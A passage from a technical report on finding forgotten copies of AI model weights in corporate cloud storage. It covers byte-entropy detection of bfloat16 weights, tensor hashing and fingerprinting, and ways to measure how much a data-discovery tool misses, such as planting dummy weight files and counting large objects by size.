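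But the integration that vendors describe is mostly for finding personal data in the material that a model learns from or uses. Cortex's AI-SPM uses the DSPM engine to identify sensitive training data. Google Cloud can profile the training and tuning data on its AI platform, but its discovery service does not scan the contents of files in its "AI Models" group. Wiz's *DSPM for AI* does scan "model artifacts", but for sensitive data such as health records and passwords, so it would find nothing to report in copy A.

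Palo Alto Networks probably has the most complete set of tools for finding forgotten weights. Cortex lists buckets and disks and can show who has access, and Prisma AIRS recognises weight file formats. But according to the company's instructions, customers still have to give Prisma AIRS each model's address. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor the other vendors that make this argument have published a test of how many forgotten weight files their products find together.

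A customer doesn't have to wait for a vendor to combine these tools. A script could check file headers and send likely weight files to a model scanner, including those in old versions, detached volumes and snapshots once somebody had made them readable. But it would miss a 140 GB file of raw numbers with no header.

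## Recognising weights from the numbers themselves

The safetensors header test fails on files without a header, such as the separate weight files of large ONNX models, the pieces of a Zarr array store and damaged files missing their beginning. A program can still recognise many of them because trained weights use only a small part of the range their number format allows.

The numbers can also help identify whose model a file contains. A header seldom does, because an AI company's buckets hold many public models in the same formats as its own, often with the same tensor names.

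### Why every second byte is predictable

Bfloat16, the 2-byte number type of most large language models, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits for the rough size of the number and 7 fraction bits for the detail. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, give the formula:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

The weight 0.02, for example, has sign 0, exponent 121 and fraction 36/128:

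2⁻⁶ × (1 + 36/128) ≈ 0.02

In binary this is `0 01111001 0100100`, which makes the two bytes `3C A4`. Files usually store the lower byte first, as `A4 3C`. The higher byte, 3C, contains the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent, so every positive weight between about 0.008 and 0.031 has the same higher byte. Negative weights of that size have BC, which differs only in the sign bit.

Most trained weights are about this small. Training starts from small random numbers and usually moves each one only a little, and many training methods also pull large weights back toward zero. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations between 0.015 and 0.05 in base models on Hugging Face. The table shows what the higher byte would be if a model's weights followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve around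 zero with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Size of the weight, ignoring its sign | Higher byte | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 to 0.125 | 3D or BD | 11.8% |
| 0.008 to 0.031 | 3C or BC | 57.8% |
| 0.002 to 0.008 | 3B or BB | 22.6% |
| 0.0005 to 0.002 | 3A or BA | 5.8% |
| Anything else | Other values | 2.0% |

Eight of the 256 possible values account for 98 per cent of the higher bytes. In random data, any eight values would account for about 3 per cent. The lower byte contains the last exponent bit and the fraction, and its 256 values are almost equally common.

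### Measuring the pattern with entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable data is. For bytes, a program counts how often each value occurs, turns the counts into shares p, and calculates:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose a file contains only four byte values, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per byte

A file that repeats a single byte value has an entropy of 0, and random bytes have the maximum of 8. For the weights in the table, the higher bytes have an entropy of about 2.7 and the lower bytes almost 8. A program has to measure the two sets separately, because together they have an entropy of about 6.2, which is similar to that of many ordinary program files.

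Measurements of real models come close to this calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that the 8-bit exponents of recent language models have an entropy of about 2.6 bits, and that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three well-known models, in which the seven most common exponents cover more than 95 per cent of the weights. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, measured a wider range of 2.69 to 3.35 bits. *LEXI* (2026) reports at most about 3 bits for a small model that combines a Transformer with another kind of network.

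The researchers measured entropy to make models smaller, not to find them, so they report no false-alarm rates. But their results suggest a simple test:

1. Read 64 KB from anywhere in the file.
2. Separate the bytes in odd positions from those in even positions.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set.
4. Check that one set is close to 8 bits and the other is below about 4.
5. In the set with low entropy, check that the common values come in pairs such as 3C and BC, with both members about equally frequent.

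The last check works because positive and negative weights are about equally common. The program has to separate the bytes into four sets for 4-byte numbers, which training programs use for their more precise copy of the weights.

The thresholds need to allow for some variation because the pattern differs within a model. Bravo and colleagues took 48 chunks of 256 KB from the largest tensors of each of six models. Some chunks had nearly identical mixtures of exponents, while others differed widely. A program that looked for one exact mixture would miss many of the chunks.

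The test works anywhere in the numbers, so it suits tools that sample from random places and almost always miss a safetensors header. A detector trained on examples, as Magika is, could presumably learn the same pattern.

### Compressed and encrypted weights

The pattern weakens as the number format gets smaller. FP8, a format with 8 bits per weight, has no alternation between predictable and unpredictable bytes, because each weight is a single byte. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) reports that FP8 exponents are still uneven, but they leave less to detect. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, compressed a bfloat16 model to 67 per cent of its size but an FP8 model to only 83 per cent. The FP8 result corresponds to about 6.6 bits per byte:

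0.83 × 8 ≈ 6.6

The evidence on 4-bit weights conflicts. Heilper and Singer found that the 4-bit values looked close to random and could hardly be compressed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found that plain 4-bit formats take up 6 to 10 times as much space as their information requires, so each 4-bit number holds less than 1 bit of information.

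The method of rounding probably explains most of the difference. With one scale for a whole tensor, a few large weights set the range and most of the others round to the same few values near zero. Practical formats divide a tensor into small blocks, each with its own scale. In NF4, a method that *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes, a program takes 64 weights at a time, divides them by the largest and rounds each to one of 16 levels chosen to suit a normal curve. This spreads the weights more evenly over the 16 codes. For two other block-based formats, one of them 4-bit, Tan and colleagues found only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much space as necessary. At 4 bits per weight, that is about 3.1 to 3.6 bits of information:

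4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 and 4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.6

The scales are easier to detect. In DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, they take up 39 GB of a 395 GB 4-bit version, and Heilper and Singer compressed them to 55 per cent of their original size. A program could look for them at regular intervals. In one common GGUF format, each block of 32 weights takes up 18 bytes, 2 for the scale and 16 for the weights, so the scale's more predictable byte recurs every 18 bytes. This pattern could help identify a fragment of copy F, the invented company's 4-bit model. The complete file doesn't need such a test, because it begins with the letters GGUF.

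A scanner can't recognise encrypted weights by looking for patterns in the numbers, because strong encryption produces data that is "effectively indistinguishable from random", according to *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (2025). If an engineer encrypted a model before uploading it, the storage provider's keys can't decrypt it, and the scanner can use only the file's name and size.

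Ordinary compression has nearly the same effect. Ransomware detectors treat entropy near 8 as a sign of encrypted or compressed data and need finer statistics to tell the two apart, according to *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025). A program therefore has to decompress a compressed Zarr piece before testing it. Compression designed for models is harder to handle because it removes the unevenness the test relies on. Zhang and colleagues' format packs the exponents into a compact code and stores the signs and fractions, which already look random, in a separate array.

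### Other data that resembles weights

Sound recordings and medical images often use 16-bit whole numbers. The higher byte of a small whole number is also predictable, so a test based on entropy alone would flag many of these files as weights. But the higher bytes in a quiet recording are mostly 00 and FF, so checking for pairs such as 3C and BC would rule it out.

Scientific measurements are harder to exclude, especially in 4-byte formats, which scientists use as much as AI engineers do. Measurement errors may cluster around zero just as weights do. But many other scientific arrays are smooth, like a map of temperatures in which each point is close in value to the next, so each number helps to predict its neighbour. Neighbouring weights have much less in common. When Bravo and colleagues encoded exponents in pairs instead of singly, they lowered the entropy by no more than 0.235 bits per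 exponent. A program could therefore reject arrays in which neighbouring numbers are very similar.

Some of the most convincing false matches are the intermediate results that a model calculates while running. Heilper and Singer found that these have exponents similar to those of the model's weights, as did *LEXI*. An AI company that saves these results for research could have terabytes of them.

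Short fragments are harder to identify because they contain less data. According to *Attention and Representation Learning*, methods based on byte frequencies and entropy often performed poorly on short fragments, high-entropy data and unfamiliar formats. A headerless 140 GB file is much easier to identify, because a program can test samples from 100 places and check whether the results match.

### Hashes of files and tensors

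Once a program has found some weights, it can compare them with known models. Lan, Wang and colleagues counted 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 (*TensorDex*, 2026). Only 25.8 per cent were labelled with their model family, so a company can't rely on these labels to identify the models its researchers have downloaded.

The most certain way to recognise weights is to look up the whole file's hash on Hugging Face, as with the hash-named files in a download cache. Exact copies are common. Wang and colleagues found that 21 per cent of model files on Hugging Face (about 1.18 million of 5.69 million) were duplicates of other files there.

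A failed match means much less, because changing a single byte changes the hash. An engineer who loads a public model and saves it again may get shards of a different size or a header with different notes, so that none of the hashes match even though the weights are the same.

A program can avoid this problem by hashing each tensor separately. Tensor hashes stay the same when somebody renames a file, rewrites its header or divides the model into different shards. In a sample of 1,742 models, Wang and colleagues found that removing duplicate tensors saved 11.1 per cent of the storage, while removing duplicate files saved 3.8 per cent. Lan and colleagues found 741,689 unique tensors among the 961,509 in 2,890 models. Each hash takes up 16 bytes, so a list of hashes for the unique tensors is about 12 MB.

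Tensor hashes still fail when the numbers themselves change. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly all of them, and further training can change every tensor it is applied to. Adding a few words to a model's vocabulary changes the hash of the tensor that holds the vocabulary, even though most of its rows stay the same.

The company can use hashes in the other direction too, since it still has its official copy. It can hash the model's roughly 720 tensors once and give the scanner a list of about 12 KB:

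720 × 16 bytes = 11,520 bytes

A match would show that the file contains the company's own weights, and nobody could rebuild the model from the list. The scanner could read less data by checking one small tensor first. Language models usually have small tensors that scale each layer's signals. In a 70-billion-parameter model, one of these takes up about 16 KB, and the safetensors header gives its exact position. The company should choose a tensor with distinctive values, because some models may have scaling tensors that contain only ones.

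This might even identify copy F. Programs that make GGUF files usually leave these short lists unrounded and store them as 4-byte numbers. Converting a bfloat16 number to 4 bytes only adds two bytes of zeros, so a scanner can remove the zeros, hash the result and compare it with the original hash. Some converters make other changes to the lists, so the company would have to test this on one of its own files.

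### Names and shapes

Comparing tensor names and shapes takes even less computation, because both are in the header. Wang and colleagues use shapes to rule out matches quickly, because two models whose tensors have different shapes are unlikely to be versions of the same model. If the company designed its model with unusual dimensions, a header with the same dimensions would be strong evidence of a copy.

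Matching shapes are weak evidence when many models share a design. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B come from different companies, but Wang and colleagues describe their designs as almost identical apart from the layers that handle vocabulary. In Lan and colleagues' sample, 1,431 of the 2,890 models derive from Llama 3.1. Names and shapes are enough to place these models in a family, but not to distinguish two versions of the same size.

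### Fingerprints that survive changes

A weight-based fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights that stays nearly the same when the weights change slightly. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) also describes fingerprints based on a model's internal signals and on its answers to chosen questions. Only weight-based fingerprints suit a forgotten file, because the other two kinds normally require running the model. The survey warns that weight-based fingerprints may take a lot of computation for very large models.

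The simplest measure is the number of bits that differ between corresponding weights in two models. Wang and colleagues compared 311 models from four families. Further training of a base model mostly changed the last bits of each weight's fraction, while unrelated models differed almost everywhere. In 93.5 per cent of cases, a limit of 4 differing bits per weight correctly showed whether two models belonged to the same family.

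This comparison has to read both models in full. Lan and colleagues replace each tensor with an 8 KB sketch, from which a program can estimate how many bits differ between two tensors. The sketch has two rows of 1,024 counters. For every bit that is 1, a fixed rule picks a counter in each row and adds or subtracts 1. Similar tensors end up with similar counters. Sketches of the company's 720 tensors would take about 6 MB. The scanner must still read each unknown tensor once. The method also can't compare copy F with the official model directly, because both tensors must use the same number format.

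Other fingerprints summarise each layer in a single number and track how that number changes from layer to layer. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, square all the weights in a matrix, add them up and take the square root. They do this for the same type of matrix in every layer, then correlate the resulting sequence with another model's. They repeat this for each type of matrix and average the correlations.

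| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 27 | 0.311 on average |
| Different sizes in one series | 10 | 0.650 on average, 0.930 at most |
| Same base model, different later training | 20 | 0.997 at least |

The gap between 0.930 and 0.997 separates versions of one base model from everything else in the experiment. Chen and colleagues also repeated the comparisons with slight random noise added to the weights, bringing the total to more than 110 pairs. But only 37 of the original pairs had different base models. Even with no mistakes in 37 pairs, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 8 per cent.

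Some fingerprinting methods wrongly match unrelated models. An older method, which compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, gave Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B a similarity of 0.956 in the same experiments, although different companies trained them independently.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model using the singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) had already reported that further training hardly changes these values in Llama 2. He, Chen and colleagues take one matrix from each layer and use the entropy formula to measure how evenly the stretching is spread across directions. They then average the results within each of eight sections of the model,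 from the first layers to the last, so each fingerprint is only eight numbers.

In a test on 29 pairs, this method made no mistakes. Related models scored at least 0.97 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. A 4-bit version of one model scored 0.93 against the original. This is encouraging for copy F, although He and colleagues used a different 4-bit format from GGUF's. Their larger test used 120 pairs drawn from 25 models and a threshold of 0.9. The method recognised 90 per cent of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4.44 per cent of the 90 unrelated ones. He and colleagues leave the risk of accidental matches in large collections for later work.

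Fingerprints have another weakness for companies that build on public models. If a company trains Llama 3.1 further on its own confidential data, the result will have almost the same fingerprint as the public version. A tool that ignored everything resembling Llama would miss this private model too.

Chen and colleagues measure similarity more finely by comparing the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of a public instruction dataset. Its similarity to the original fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it, while scores from older fingerprinting methods stayed near 1. The measure can show that somebody has trained a model further, but not whether that person worked for the company.

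The table shows which methods could identify the six forgotten copies as the company's own, assuming that a scanner has already opened them.

| Copy | File hash | Tensor hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D, the original shards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E, training checkpoint | No | Only if it holds the final weights and the program reassembles them | Probably |
| F, 4-bit model | No | Perhaps, for the small unrounded tensors | Probably, after converting it back to ordinary numbers |

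### Why most alerts would concern public models

Suppose the company's storage contains 5,000 copies of models. Six are the forgotten copies and the other 4,994 are public models that researchers have downloaded. A perfect detector of weights would report all 5,000, and only about one alert in 833 would concern the company's own model:

6 ÷ 5,000 = 0.12 per cent

At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 400 hours.

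The company could instead report only the models that resemble its official copy. With He and colleagues' error rate, the scanner would wrongly match about 222 public copies:

4,994 × 0.0444 ≈ 222

It would match copies A to D, whose numbers are identical to the official copy's, and on average 1.8 of the two altered copies, E and F. That makes 5.8 correct alerts:

5.8 ÷ (222 + 5.8) ≈ 2.5 per cent

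About 97 per cent of the alerts would still concern public models, because these far outnumber the company's own. The error rate is also uncertain, because it is based on four mistakes in 90 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 per cent, which would mean roughly 60 to 550 false alerts.

Hashes can remove most of the public copies before the scanner compares fingerprints. If nine in ten of the downloads were unchanged and matched a list of public hashes, about 499 would remain. The scanner would then wrongly match about 22 of them:

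5.8 ÷ (22 + 5.8) ≈ 21 per cent

A person could check those 28 or so alerts in an afternoon. Grouping them would make this faster, because several may be for copies of the same public model.

If a file's hash matches that of a public file, the company can safely set it aside, because the contents are identical. A file whose fingerprint is only similar to a public model's could still be a valuable private model built on the public one. The company should therefore use fingerprints to decide which files to look at first, not to remove files from the list.

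Comparing everything with one official model also misses the company's other private models, such as an abandoned experiment that nobody registered. The scanner has no reference copy of such a model, so it can report only that the weights match no public model. Security staff would then have to ask the bucket's owner what the weights are.

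## How to measure what the tools miss

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many weight files a DSPM tool finds. Existing independent tests cover personal data, passwords and malicious code, and their results vary too much to suggest a figure for weights. A company therefore has to measure its own tool's recall. It can plant dummy weight files for the tool to find, and it can count large files independently of the tool.

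### What analysts compare

Research firms regularly compare DSPM products, but they rate features rather than detection. In *GigaOm Radar for Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) v3*, Stringfellow (2026) compared 25 products for the research firm GigaOm. Stringfellow treats automated discovery and classification as basics that every product has, and gives stars for other features, such as maps of a company's data and support for on-premises storage, but none for how much of the data a product finds.

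The analyst firms rely heavily on what vendors tell them. GigaOm uses questionnaires, briefings and desk research, then invites vendors to check its write-ups for errors. *Omdia Universe* (Strange, 2025) rated 11 vendors mainly on their questionnaire answers. Varonis received a lower score for execution because it had kept some information confidential, even though its published case studies suggested that customers were happy. Forrester also watches demonstrations and interviews customers, but the vendor chooses which ones.

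Forrester's *What To Know When Evaluating Sensitive Data Discovery And Classification Solutions* and Gartner's *Buyer’s Guide for Data Security Posture Management* (Anderson, 2026) both recommend a proof of concept, a trial in the customer's own systems. According to Forrester, accuracy rates above 95 per cent are common, and buyers should ask how much tuning those rates required. Sentra (2026), a vendor, tells buyers to check the results against known sensitive data and count the false negatives.

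Buyers of some other security products have more evidence of what those products detect. In its *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives staged a 14-step attack to see what a Bitdefender product would detect. In a comparable test of DSPM tools, a laboratory would fill its own cloud account with known files and publish the share that each tool reported.

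### A vendor's figures

IBM paid the testing firm Tolly to measure one of IBM's data discovery products. *Sensitive Data Discovery and Classification at Scale* (Tolly, 2024) reports that the product recognised 98.6 per cent of 38,000 personal details in a database and all 1,000 records in a set of 200 text files. Engineers had configured the product beforehand to use national ID numbers as its guide. The data was all readable text in neat rows, so the test did not measure how the product would handle a weight file.

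The speed test is more revealing. IBM supplied about 970 GB of files, of which 820 GB, or 85 per cent, were of types that the product did not support. Tolly still included them when it calculated the speed of a scan that took just over 26 hours:

970,000 MB ÷ 94,740 seconds ≈ 10.2 MB per second

The product scanned about 1.6 MB per second, counting only the 150 GB of supported files. A buyer who read only that it had scanned nearly a terabyte could easily assume that it had examined all of that data.

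### Independent tests on personal data

Four academic tests had less favorable results, although in three the researchers were comparing existing tools with their own method and so had a reason to choose data that suited it.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wanted to remove personal details from 400,000 scanned pages. They had no detector of their own to promote, and they tried four tools, including Presidio, Microsoft's free detector. None of the tools could detect seven of the 11 kinds of detail they sought, so they relied on people to read the pages. They measured recall for US Social Security numbers on 1,773 documents.

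*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) used 2,061 hand-labelled table columns. *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (2024) used logs from three machine-learning applications. *Scalable Discovery and Continuous Inventory of Personal Data at Rest* (Grünewald and Schurbert, 2022) tested Macie and Google's tool on three sets of personal data. Google's tool recognised only the internet addresses, Macie only the full names, and both missed the Twitter names.

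| Test | Data | Google's recall | Amazon's recall | Presidio's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and Leach | Scanned documents | 93% | 77% (Comprehend, a text analysis service) | 97% |
| Telkamp and Hulsebos | Table columns | 63% | Not tested | 62% |
| *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* | Application logs | 10% to 48% | 99% to 100% (Macie) | 99% to 100% |
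| Grünewald and Schurbert | Three sets of values | 1 of 3 sets | 1 of 3 sets (Macie) | Not tested |

Google's recall ranges from 10 to 93 per cent. Differences in settings and software versions may explain part of this range, but recall varied almost fivefold among the three sets of logs in a single test. A company therefore can't assume that a tool which finds 93 per cent of Social Security numbers will find a similar share of other kinds of data.

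High recall can also come with many false alarms. Presidio found nearly everything in the logs, but only 6 to 31 per cent of what it flagged was correct. Tools that search for passwords and keys have also raised many false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that five of nine such tools had a precision below 7 per cent, and that the best F1 score was 60 per cent.

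### The nearest test on model files

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three free scanners that look for malicious code in models. They built 170 files in pickle and PyTorch formats and sorted them into groups, so that renamed copies of a file would not count twice. One scanner, ModelScan, had a recall of 100 per cent on the groups for which it reached a verdict. But it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups with a known answer. It detected 22 of the 70 malicious groups and failed to finish analysing the other 48:

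22 ÷ 70 ≈ 31 per cent

Both figures are correct, but a company searching for forgotten weights needs the lower one, because a file the tool couldn't analyse is still forgotten.

In 15 comparisons, giving a file a misleading extension or none at all never changed a scanner's decision. That is encouraging for finding the hash-named files in download caches. However, the test left out standalone safetensors, ONNX and GGUF files. The scanners also received each file directly, so the test doesn't show whether any product would have found the files in a cloud account.

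### Recall stage by stage

Most of these tests measure only the classifier. To estimate recall for a whole scan, a company has to multiply the chances of getting through all five stages:

recall = P(listed) × P(opened | listed) × P(selected | opened) × P(classified | selected) × P(reported | classified)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the chance that the tool can open a store, given that the store is on its list. Each later factor applies only to files that passed every earlier stage. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

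| Stage | Share of arriving weight files that pass | Share of all weight files left |
|---|---|---|
| List the stores | 95% | 95% |
| Gain access | 85% | 81% |
| Select files | 80% | 65% |
| Classify them | 90% | 58% |
| Report | 95% | 55% |

No stage loses more than a fifth of the files that reach it, but the tool misses almost half of all the files. Improving file selection would help most. According to the formula, selecting every file would raise recall from 55 to 69 per cent, while a perfect classifier would raise it only to 61 per cent.

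The company has to measure each factor on the files that reach that stage. Suppose half its forgotten copies are safetensors shards and half are large GGUF files. The tool's size limit excludes every GGUF file, and its classifier recognises safetensors but not GGUF. Only the safetensors files reach the classifier, and it recognises all of them, so recall for these two stages together is 50 per cent. In a separate test on an equal mix of the two formats, the classifier would score 50 per cent, and multiplying that by the 50 per cent of files that get past the size limit would wrongly give 25 per cent.

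### Planting dummy weight files

A seeded test measures all five stages at once. The company plants files that look like model weights, waits for the tool to scan, and counts how many the tool reports.

A good dummy has a valid header, realistic tensor names and the right length. Its numbers should be drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.02 and stored as bfloat16, so that they also pass a test based on the numbers. A file full of zeros would fail that test even with a valid header. The dummy is untrained, so a thief would gain nothing from it. Thirty 5 GB dummies take up 150 GB, which costs a few dollars a month to store in ordinary buckets.

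The dummies should vary in the ways that real copies do.

| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Format | Safetensors, GGUF, old and new PyTorch files, a checkpoint in a tar archive, raw numbers with no header |
| Size | 20 MB, 5 GB, 40 GB |
| Name | An ordinary model name, a hash, `backup-march.tar` |
| Account | The main account, a test account, a Region that the company seldom uses |
| Store | A bucket, an old version in a bucket, archive storage, a detached volume, a snapshot whose volume is gone |

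Testing every combination would take hundreds of files, so the company should choose the combinations that its engineers are most likely to create. The test then has five steps:

1. Somebody who doesn't run the DSPM tool creates the dummies and keeps a private record of their locations, formats, sizes and hashes.
2. That person leaves them the way an engineer would. For example, they delete shards from a bucket with versioning, or take a snapshot of a volume and then delete the volume.
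3. The tool runs on its usual schedule and settings. Nobody adds a rule for the dummies' names.
4. The company checks what happened to each dummy. The tool may have reported it as a model, counted it without identifying it, or left no trace of it.
5. The same person deletes every dummy, including old versions and snapshots, and checks the deletions against the record.

A small text file of fake card numbers beside each dummy helps show why a tool missed the dummy. If the tool reports the card numbers but not the weights, it can read the store, so it must have missed the dummy at a later stage. If it reports neither, it may never have opened the store, and the company should check permissions and keys first.

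New dummy files can make a tool look better than it is, because some scans give priority to recently changed files. Leaving some dummy files in place for six months or a year would make the test fairer. The company can also repeat the test after a major update to the tool.

### What 30 out of 30 means

Suppose the company plants 30 dummies and the tool reports all of them. The tool could still have a real weakness and have been lucky. If it misses a share m of such files, its chance of finding all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5 per cent:

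m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 per cent

A tool that finds all 30 dummies could still have a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of dummies.

| Dummies planted, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the tool finds 27 of the 30, the best estimate of its miss rate is 10 per cent, but by the same standard the true rate could be as high as about 24 per cent.

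These limits apply only to the kinds of copy the company planted. Thirty safetensors shards in ordinary buckets give no information about snapshots. If the company instead plants five dummies in each of six kinds of place, a tool that finds them all could still have a miss rate of up to 45 per cent for any one kind. The calculation also assumes that the tool has a separate chance to miss each dummy. The 28 shards of one model in one folder should count as a single dummy, because a tool that finds one will probably find the rest.

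One or two dummies are enough when a fixed rule decides the result. For example, a tool that doesn't support GGUF will miss every GGUF dummy. Repetition matters more when chance affects the result, such as when a tool samples files at random. For a first test, a few dummies in many different places will usually reveal more than 30 in one bucket.

### Counting by size instead of type

A seeded test can't reveal a kind of copy that nobody thought to plant. For that the company needs another count, one that includes everything large enough to be a model, whatever its type:

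1. Get a list of the objects in every bucket, including old versions. Amazon's S3 Inventory, for example, can produce such a list every day or week.
2. List every volume and snapshot in every Region, with its size and date.
3. Keep each object over 1 GB, each folder whose files add up to more than 10 GB, and each volume or snapshot over 10 GB.
4. Compare the totals with the cloud providers' bills. If the company pays to store 12 petabytes in buckets and its lists add up to 10, the other 2 may be in accounts that nobody listed or in unfinished uploads.
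5. Check the headers of the files that a program can read, and ask the owners about everything else.

For a company that already uses Macie, its counts of unreadable objects offer a quicker but rougher start.

The full list would include all six of the invented company's forgotten copies, provided the company pays the bill for the test account. The shards in copies A and B would appear as 56 objects of 5 GB each. The training checkpoint (E) and the compressed model (F) would each appear as one large object. Copies C and D would appear only as a volume and a snapshot, with no indication of what they contain.

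Most of the list would be false alarms, such as videos, database backups and training data, but the company could easily rule out many of them by checking their headers. Public models would remain on the list after that check, and the company would have to remove them by comparing hashes. It shouldn't dismiss a whole backup system because its owner says it contains only backups, since a backup of a training machine may contain weights. The remaining work may take weeks, which is easier to justify for a yearly count than for a tool that sends alerts every day.

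A list of objects over 1 GB would also leave out array stores, which split a model into thousands of small pieces. The company can find these by adding up the file sizes in each folder, including its subfolders. A small model can still fall below both the object and folder limits. One with a billion parameters takes up only about 0.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the company should base its limits on the smallest model it wants to protect.

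Snapshots are the hardest items to check, because the list gives the size of the original volume but not the files on it. A snapshot of a 4 TB volume could contain 28 copies of the company's model or none. The company can restore snapshots to volumes and read the file names, starting with snapshots whose original volumes no longer exist. If nobody needs a snapshot and no law requires the company to keep it, deleting it unopened is simpler and removes any weights it contains. But if the company wants to count its forgotten copies, it has to open at least some of the snapshots before deleting them.

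### Estimating what both counts miss

The two counts together can give an estimate of how many copies remain unknown. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the DSPM tool finds 40 forgotten copies and the size list, after all the checks, finds 30. Of these, 24 are the same copies. The company counts a set of shards as one copy and matches copies by location, since two copies of a model can have identical contents. The tool found 24 of the 30 copies on the size list, or 80 per cent. If it did equally well on copies that aren't on that list, its 40 finds are 80 per cent of the total:

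estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

known copies = 40 + 30 − 24 = 46

About four copies therefore remain unknown. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the total could be as high as about 55 by the usual formula.

The method assumes that the two counts miss copies independently, which is often untrue. If 20 more copies are in accounts that neither count covers, the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70.

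Copies that are merely difficult to find have a similar effect. Suppose the company really has 80 copies. Forty are in ordinary buckets, where each method finds 90 per cent of them, and 40 are in awkward places, where each finds 10 per cent. Each method finds 40 copies in all (36 easy ones and 4 hard ones). On average they have 32.8 in common, nearly all of them easy:

40 × 40 ÷ 32.8 ≈ 49

The company would know of about 47 copies and believe that it had found almost everything, with 33 still missing.

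The estimate will instead be too high if the tool skips large files and the size list leaves out small ones, because the two will have few copies in common. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Comparing the sizes of the copies each method found would reveal this problem.

When both methods have the same blind spots, the company should treat the estimate as a minimum. To make it more reliable, the company can keep the two methods as separate as possible. For example, different people can compile the size list from bills and inventories without using the DSPM tool's list of accounts. If a planted dummy in a test account is missing from both the tool's report and the size list, any real weights in that account are probably missing from both too.
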